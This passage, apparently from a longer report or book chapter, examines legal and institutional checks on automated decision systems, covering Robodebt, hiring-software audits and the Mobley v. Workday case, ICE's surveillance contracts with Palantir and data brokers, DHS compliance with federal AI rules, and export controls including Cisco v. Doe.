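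The department tried the same approach in federal court in 2019. It recalculated the debt of the first applicant, Madeleine Masterton, to zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. But her case led it to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who told it in September that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone. A few days later it settled a second case, which Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato, and the court declared her averaged debt invalid.

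Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded or cancelled these debts, and a class action won another A$112 million in 2021. These sums are from Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022, and the commission obtained more than 958,000 documents. Many had never come up in the class action, and some suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. The victims used this new evidence to reopen their settlement, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to SBS, so the average is roughly A$3,800 before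 deductions. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments on individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Few individuals have faced consequences. The anti-corruption commission examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two, Withnell and Serena Wilson, who had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, because important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

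Both benefits scandals resemble Tuskegee, where the officials who received Peter Buxtun's complaint were also running the study. Unlike Palmen, Carney had real power, but only over one debt at a time. The scheme ended when the government faced a ruling that would apply to everyone. Amato's lawyers had to show only that the law did not allow averaging, not how often it was wrong. Pi and colleagues, who studied 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems, recommend framing such challenges around people's procedural rights rather than only as technical disputes. SyRI's opponents won in a similar way.

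### Hiring software and the law

Robodebt's victims at least found out, sometimes from a debt collector, that the government was demanding money from them. A job applicant whom software ranks 400th usually gets a rejection or no reply, and doesn't know how other applicants fared. Legislators and courts have tried several ways to find discrimination that neither applicants nor engineers can see.

#### New York's audits

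New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such software.

The auditor calculates the percentage of each sex and ethnic group that the software selects, then divides it by the percentage for the group selected most often. If the software selects 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software. The law also doesn't cover age or disability.

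Researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and an employer can decide for itself that a recruiter's involvement puts its software outside the law's definition. Wright and his colleagues pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer is complying with the law or evading it.

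*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received two in two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

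#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, American employment law forbids some practices that harm a protected group even if nobody intended the harm. The law binds employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday might be an agent because its software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Chang argues that this theory should apply to companies whose software scores people, but not to those that only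 supply a database.

In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had told the court that its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period, though Chang reports that figure as the number processed. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims that the software may penalise disabled people indirectly, for example by marking down gaps in employment (FMG Law).

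Unlike an engineer's refusal, a judgment against Workday could put pressure on the whole market. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and rival vendors would have to worry about the same liability, so employers could not escape the problem by switching supplier. Engineers at Workday and its rivals could also make a stronger case for testing by pointing to the cost of losing in court.

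But the plaintiffs could still lose. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday argues that its customers choose which features to switch on, that their recruiters make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

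These are serious arguments. If an employer has never switched on the scoring, the scoring can't have caused its rejections. But Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. Applicants may therefore lose partly because nobody recorded the data they need to prove their case. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and the case will be four years old when Lin hears the motions on 9 March 2027.

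Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has withdrawn from this area. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website, and in April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Neither step changed the statute, so applicants can still sue. Some states have added protections. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the AI.

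#### Colorado and the European Union

The AI act that Colorado's legislature passed in 2024 covers software for hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. Developers and the companies that use their systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The companies using the systems must also assess the risks every year, let people appeal decisions, and tell the state's attorney general if they discover that a system has discriminated. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect, and technology companies lobbied for changes. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to the end of June 2026 while the argument over a rewrite continued.

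The EU's AI Act classes hiring software and systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. Developers must check their training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, if they need it to detect and correct bias. That would remove one of the main obstacles for an engineer who wants to compare how a system treats different groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

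Companies reasonably complained that it is hard to comply with a rule before standards explain what compliance involves. But an engineer who told her manager in 2024 that the law would soon require bias testing has seen her best argument weaken each time a deadline was postponed.

### Whether audits are enough

The best case for audits is the one that Buolamwini and Gebru published in *Gender Shades*, after which three companies quickly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. If measuring a problem is enough to embarrass a company into fixing it, a law that requires measurement may need little else. But those researchers chose the companies themselves, tested the products without asking permission and published what they found. The legal schemes work differently:

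| Check | Who does it | Who sees the data | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law | An auditor whom the employer or vendor pays | The auditor; the public gets a summary | Publication |
| Colorado's act, as passed | The company | The attorney general, on request | A report to the attorney general, who may sue |
| EU high-risk duties | Usually the developer | Regulators, on request | Correction or withdrawal, and possible fines |
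| Mobley's lawsuit | Each side's experts | Both sides, under court orders | Damages or an injunction if he wins |

An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason to choose a lenient method, and that choice can change the audit's finding. The invented fraud score clears 96 per cent of group A and 82 per cent of group B, a ratio of about 0.85. Because this is above the 0.8 guideline, an auditor could truthfully report no warning sign, even though honest families in group B face 4.5 times the risk of a false accusation.

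Applicants usually can't audit hiring software themselves because they don't know which employers used it. The court had to order Workday to hand over its customer list, according to SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. In a separate case from January 2026, applicants are suing Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, under consumer-reporting law. They argue that they should have been able to see and correct the profiles it made of them, as people can with a credit report.

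A bad result also has to reach someone who will act on it. The Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with Robodebt. PwC wrote a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that independent experts be able to examine the government's algorithms, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. This duty would make it riskier to mislead him, but he would still have to know what to ask for. In 2017 he had the 2014 legal advice, but officials withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that the scheme had never changed. Anyone in the department who had seen those instructions could have told him.

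## When the government is the customer: procurement, warrants and export controls

A state that buys a surveillance system has little reason to restrain itself, but its separate bodies can restrain one another. In Australia, officials misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt, and a Royal Commission later exposed them. Legislators approve the funding, procurement offices write the contracts, judges can halt a programme, and inspectors and data protection authorities can read the files. An engineer's refusal to build something for a government will usually matter only if one of these bodies agrees with her.

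American immigration enforcement tests all of these safeguards, because the president wants more surveillance and Congress has funded it. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion over several years. ICE could use that money to keep operating during a budget standoff over deportations in early 2026. The number of AI systems ICE uses nearly doubled in 2025, to 51, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

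### What became of the ICE contracts

Palantir has worked with ICE since 2014. In 2019 more than 200 of its employees signed a letter about that work to the chief executive, Alex Karp, and Palantir renewed its main ICE contract the same summer. In April 2025 it won almost $30 million more for ImmigrationOS, software to help ICE choose its targets, find them and manage the logistics (TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*). About a dozen former employees then published a letter condemning its work for the Trump administration. According to WGBH (2025), so few spoke out because Palantir asks most people who leave to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and because many still own its shares.

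After a Border Patrol officer shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis in January 2026, a Palantir employee wrote on the company's internal chat, "We need an understanding of our involvement here" (Fortune, 2026). Even inside the company, some people evidently did not know what their work was for. Palantir gave part of the answer in a March letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which said that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs the Border Patrol, is not its customer (Palantir, 2026). ICE is a customer, and it had begun using a new Palantir app called ELITE in Minneapolis that winter.

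Employees of other suppliers protested too:

| Company | Work for immigration agencies | Protest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Case files, ImmigrationOS, ELITE | Staff in 2019 and 2026, former staff in 2025 | ICE bought more |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | Staff letter, 2018 | Kept the contract |
| Amazon | Hosting for Palantir and others | Staff letter, 2018 | Kept the customers |
| Google | Cloud services | Staff petitions, 2019 and 2026 | Made no promise to stop |
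| Chef | Software for managing servers | A former employee withdrew his code, 2019 | Said it would let its contracts lapse |
| Capgemini | Tracing people for ICE | French unions and politicians, 2026 | Said it would sell the subsidiary |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in 2018 that the ICE contract covered email, calendars and documents. A cloud contract can expand to other uses. ICE now also has a translation tool for immigration interviews, developed with Microsoft's Azure cloud. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the tool had been running for a year before the public list of AI systems listed it as in use.

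Of the cases here, Chef comes closest to a successful individual refusal. Seth Vargo, a former employee, learned that ICE was a customer and deleted open-source code of his that Chef's products relied on. Some customers' systems stopped working. Chef restored the code from copies within hours and defended the contract, but within days it said it would not renew with ICE or CBP. The ICE contract was worth roughly $95,000, and other companies sold similar software.

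The French consultancy Capgemini decided in February 2026 to sell its American subsidiary after France's finance minister joined the unions in asking what the subsidiary was doing for ICE. But selling a subsidiary passes the contract to a new owner, and the work for ICE can continue unchanged.

Palantir's case for staying deserves a hearing because it goes beyond the claim that somebody else would do the work. Palantir argues in its letter that protecting rights requires engaging with the institutions that can violate them. It says that ELITE shows officers whether a person has a court-ordered stay or a legal status that rules out deportation, and that the platform keeps a permanent log of every search. Officers with bad data may well arrest the wrong people. Bad government software also does harm. In August 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent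 department of ICE and CBP, found that ICE had spent millions on inadequate tools, which hurt its fentanyl investigations (Wilkinson (2026), in *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx*).

But a log deters misuse only if somebody reads it. In 2025 the administration gutted the DHS office that handled civil rights complaints. Five ICE officials interviewed for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) said that ELITE is standard on every deportation officer's phone, and that officers without completed background checks were still working in all their regions. One new recruit said that officers could open the app before they had full clearance. Palantir can build the log, but it can't decide whom ICE hires or whether anyone investigates them.

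### Data that agencies buy instead of getting a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Phone apps collect much the same information, and nobody has to be made to hand it over:

1. A weather app records where a phone is, every few minutes.
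2. An advertising company gets the records from the app and sells them to a data broker.
3. An agency subscribes to the broker's service, draws a box around a building on a map, and sees which phones were inside.
4. It follows one of them back to the place where it spends the night, which is usually enough to identify the owner.

Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* limits the state's power to compel companies to hand over data but not its power to buy it. An older federal statute forbids phone and internet companies to give customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover data brokers. The agencies also argue that common sense says detectives shouldn't have to work with less information than a private company can buy. The reply is that police, unlike companies, can use the information to arrest people. *Carpenter* also rested partly on the idea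 that people do not really choose to share a record of all their movements, which applies equally to location data collected by a weather app.

An agency can also get round a decision not to collect data by buying it. In 2014 the homeland security secretary cancelled ICE's plan for a national database of licence-plate sightings, soon after The Washington Post reported the plan. By 2018 ICE was paying for access to a private database of sightings.

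The inspector general had more success for a while. In 2023 he found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without completing the privacy assessments the law required, and that an employee had apparently used the data to track co-workers. Early in 2024, ICE said it had stopped buying such data. In 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE was buying location data again, through a tool that draws on hundreds of millions of phones.

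Other brokers sell addresses, vehicle records and similar files. In August 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported on records indicating that ICE wanted to load LexisNexis data into a Palantir system. The following month, ICE gave a contested surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, a LexisNexis competitor (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*). Palantir says that it only brings together data ICE already has access to. That is a fair description of its role, but ICE can buy access to more data.

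In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped government agencies from buying records that they would need a court order to demand. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that it would deprive investigators of information that anyone else could still buy, and the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed the first state law of this kind in 2025, but it restricts only the state's own police and not federal agencies such as ICE.

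Judges have been more willing to limit the sharing of data that the government collected itself. In 2025 a group of states sued to stop ICE from using the records of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a federal judge limited what ICE could have. Court filings later showed that ICE had shared Medicaid data with Palantir even after his order, according to WAMU's *D.C. area nurses join nationwide protests over sharing of health data* (2026). But because the states' case was still open, the government had to account for its actions to a judge who could punish it, which no petition to Palantir could have achieved.

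### What a buyer can insist on

A public body has more power over a surveillance system before it signs the contract than at any later time. It can demand several things:

- an impact assessment, in which officials write down who could be harmed and how, before anyone uses the system
- a published inventory, so that outsiders know the system exists
- testing on people like those it will judge
- audit rights, which let the buyer or an inspector see the supplier's records
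- a power to terminate the contract

American federal agencies nearly always have the last of these, because standard clauses let them end a contract whenever it suits the government.

Amsterdam spent years building Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and tried harder than most to make it fair. An early version wrongly flagged migrants too often. The developers corrected that, but when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased in other ways and no better than caseworkers at finding problems. After these results, the alderman in charge cancelled it. Nobody had to refuse to work on it, but his decision depended on a city government willing to accept a disappointing result after paying for the model.

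ICE has changed course at this stage too. In 2017 it told suppliers it wanted software to predict which visa holders would contribute to society and which would commit crimes. It had to publish its requirements to attract bids, so outside experts could read them, and 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote that no algorithm could do this. In May 2018 ICE dropped the idea and decided to pay people to do the vetting.

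In October 2026, ICE cancelled a competition to run the software that tracks visa screening and chose Palantir's Foundry platform instead (Kimery, 2026, *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*). The notice gave no price, schedule or reason for the choice, according to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026).

A contract can also give one level of government some power over another. Illinois forbids its police to share licence-plate data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 a state audit found that Flock, which runs plate-reading cameras for thousands of police forces, had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock paused its work with federal agencies, and the city of Evanston ended its contract with the company. Flock then reinstalled cameras without permission, and the city had to order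 it to remove them.

#### How DHS met the rules, or didn't

The Trump administration's rules for federal AI are stricter on paper than one might expect. Since April 2025, a system has counted as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff and offer people an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and from 3 April 2026 they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that fell short. The rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, as Frances Kelsey did.

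Unlike Merrell, however, an agency reviews its own application. In January 2026 ICE officers were already using their face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, although ICE had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential effects, as FedScoop reported. DHS published its updated inventory in July, months after the deadline. Its main ways of satisfying the rules were these:

| What DHS did | Example | Effect |
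|---|---|---|
| Filled in the missing safeguards late | Most of its high-impact systems | Nobody outside knows what happened from April to July |
| Called a working system a pilot | ICE's licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025 | Small, short pilots are exempt, and ICE deleted the entries on safeguards |
| Lowered the risk rating | A CBP identity app for travellers | CBP deleted its risk entries and gave no reason |
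| Retired the system | ICE's "Hurricane Score" | ICE stopped using it |

Starting in 2019, ICE used the Hurricane Score to rate immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The score disappeared soon after ICE would have had to justify it, so it may be the best example of a procurement rule ending a surveillance system at the agency. But ICE gave no reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not been much help.

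DHS also keeps tools out of the high-impact category by pointing out that a person reviews the output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a fallacy. People tend to defer to computer output, so an officer who sees a name and a high confidence score may not review the result closely.

Outside reviewers disagree about how bad the inventory is, mostly because they asked different questions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the January version contained the required information (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026)), though an agency can provide all of it and still disclose very little about how well a tool works. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency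 Law*, concluded that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal standards.

In October 2026, DHS added a provision that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including the prohibitions (Wilkinson 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). A waiver may be justified, such as in an emergency that nobody foresaw. But the prohibitions are still much like Google's weapons pledge, because the organization they bind can lift them.

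Statutes are harder to waive, but an agency can ignore one if nobody can enforce it. A 2002 law requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of new systems that hold personal information and, where practicable, to publish the assessment. Loftus found that the government had never published an assessment for ELITE. When a privacy group sued over a missing assessment for the 2020 census, an appeals court ruled in 2019 that the group had suffered no injury that entitled it to sue.

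In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli maker of spyware that can read the messages on a phone. President Biden had restricted federal use of commercial spyware the year before, and within weeks of the signing officials ordered ICE to stop work while they checked the contract against his order. The Trump administration lifted the stop at the end of August 2025. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google seven years earlier over its search engine project, Dragonfly, and now investigates government contracts, noticed and reported the change. His work on procurement records may have done more about surveillance than his resignation did.

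### Selling surveillance abroad

When a foreign government buys surveillance technology, its procurement office will not protect the people the government watches, and often its courts won't either. The seller's government can still block the export. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on leaked emails, procurement records and other documents, that American companies had helped build China's policing systems over two decades. IBM, for example, had worked with a Chinese defence contractor in 2009 to design a national police database. A Chinese company that had once sold IBM's i2 analysis software later built similar software, which police in Xinjiang used to flag Uyghurs for detention. The American companies said that they had followed the law.

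Most American sales of surveillance technology to China were probably legal. After the massacre around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned exports of crime-control equipment to China. The ban covered handcuffs and fingerprint equipment but not ordinary servers, cameras or databases, which a surveillance state mainly relies on. The AP later reported that five administrations, of both parties, had allowed sales of this technology and sometimes helped to arrange them.

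The United States has had more effect when it targeted customers instead of products. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List over the repression in Xinjiang, including police bureaus, the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition company Megvii. Anyone sending them American technology now needs a licence. This binds every American seller, much as the 1978 rule on the South African police did. It has a similar weakness, because a listed buyer can use a middleman or a Chinese substitute, and Hikvision is still one of the largest camera makers in the world.

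The EU's 2021 export rules are based on a product's purpose. Exporters need a licence for listed surveillance tools. They may also need one for an unlisted tool designed for covert surveillance if the authorities warn them that the buyer may use it for repression. Exporters must report that risk if they find it in their own checks. But the rule for unlisted tools may not cover a camera mounted openly on a pole, and each member state decides on licences for its own companies.

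Export law can shut down a company if prosecutors enforce it. In 2019, campaign groups filed a complaint alleging that the German spyware maker FinFisher had supplied Turkey without a licence. Prosecutors searched its offices and moved to seize its accounts. The company went into insolvency in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former executives in 2023. Other spyware makers, many of them outside the EU, took over much of the market.

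#### Cisco v. Doe

In 2011, followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, sued Cisco over its role in China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system. They alleged that Cisco had designed parts of the system in California, knowing that the police would use it to find Falun Gong members. They also alleged that officers had quoted intercepted emails to prisoners while torturing them. Their evidence included a presentation leaked from Cisco in 2008 that listed fighting Falun Gong among the Chinese police's aims. Cisco denies wrongdoing.

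The plaintiffs suing Cisco relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over breaches of international law but does not specify which breaches. In 2004 the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise new claims in limited circumstances, and an appeals court let the Cisco case go ahead in 2023. On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that courts may not create new claims under the statute at all, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett writing for six of the nine justices. The Court also held that a separate 1991 law on torture covers anyone who "subjects" a person to torture but not those who help. The vote on that part was 8–1, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026).

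The Court's reasoning was about who should make the rule, and it did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. A verdict against Cisco would have required an American court to find that China's government had broken international law, with consequences for foreign policy, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to define such offences. This is again the respectable argument for elected government. But Congress has had decades to write a rule about companies that assist foreign repression, and the Justice Department took Cisco's side in the case (Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026)).

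In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, Scheffer (2026) warns that some companies may now see a profit in helping repressive governments. Scheffer, the first American ambassador for war crimes issues, joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. He may overstate how much the ruling changes, because by his own figures only 52 of some 300 suits under the statute had succeeded by 2022. He also notes that state and foreign courts remain open. In France, investigating judges have charged executives of the company Amesys with complicity in torture over an internet monitoring system it sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya in 2007.

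### Whether states need their suppliers too much to restrain them

Reis (2025) offers an explanation for these failures in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*. States compete with one another and get much of their power from companies' technology, so they have a reason to rely on the strongest companies and remove whatever slows those companies down. Reis concludes that regulation alone will not be enough and that the researchers and engineers who build AI should get more attention.

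The American government backed Cisco in court and let companies sell to Chinese police. ICE is moving its systems onto Palantir's platform, and each move makes it harder to leave. ICE can swap one data broker for another fairly easily, as its dealings with LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters suggest. But if its case files, target lists and visa checks all run on Palantir's software, replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding the agency's daily work. *ICE's Favorite Companies Pumped More Than $12 Million In Political Dollars* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports on the suppliers' political spending around the midterm elections and notes that Karp gave $1 million to a pro-Trump fund in late 2024.

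The argument is weaker as a reason to rely on employees. A government that depends on a company also has a reason to punish it for interrupting supply on grounds of conscience, as Anthropic found. Palantir's employees have not changed its work for ICE, though they have had since 2019 to do so.

Dependence also matters less to a court than to an agency, because judges do not need the software. Police in the German state of Hesse had used a Palantir system since 2017 to search and connect their databases. Civil liberties campaigners challenged the law that allowed this, along with a similar one in Hamburg. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled both unconstitutional because they let the police analyse data about large numbers of people, including witnesses and victims, without enough evidence of a specific danger. The court immediately voided the law in Hamburg, which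 had not yet begun using such a system, but gave Hesse until the end of September to write a narrower one. Hesse passed a new law and its police continued to use Palantir.
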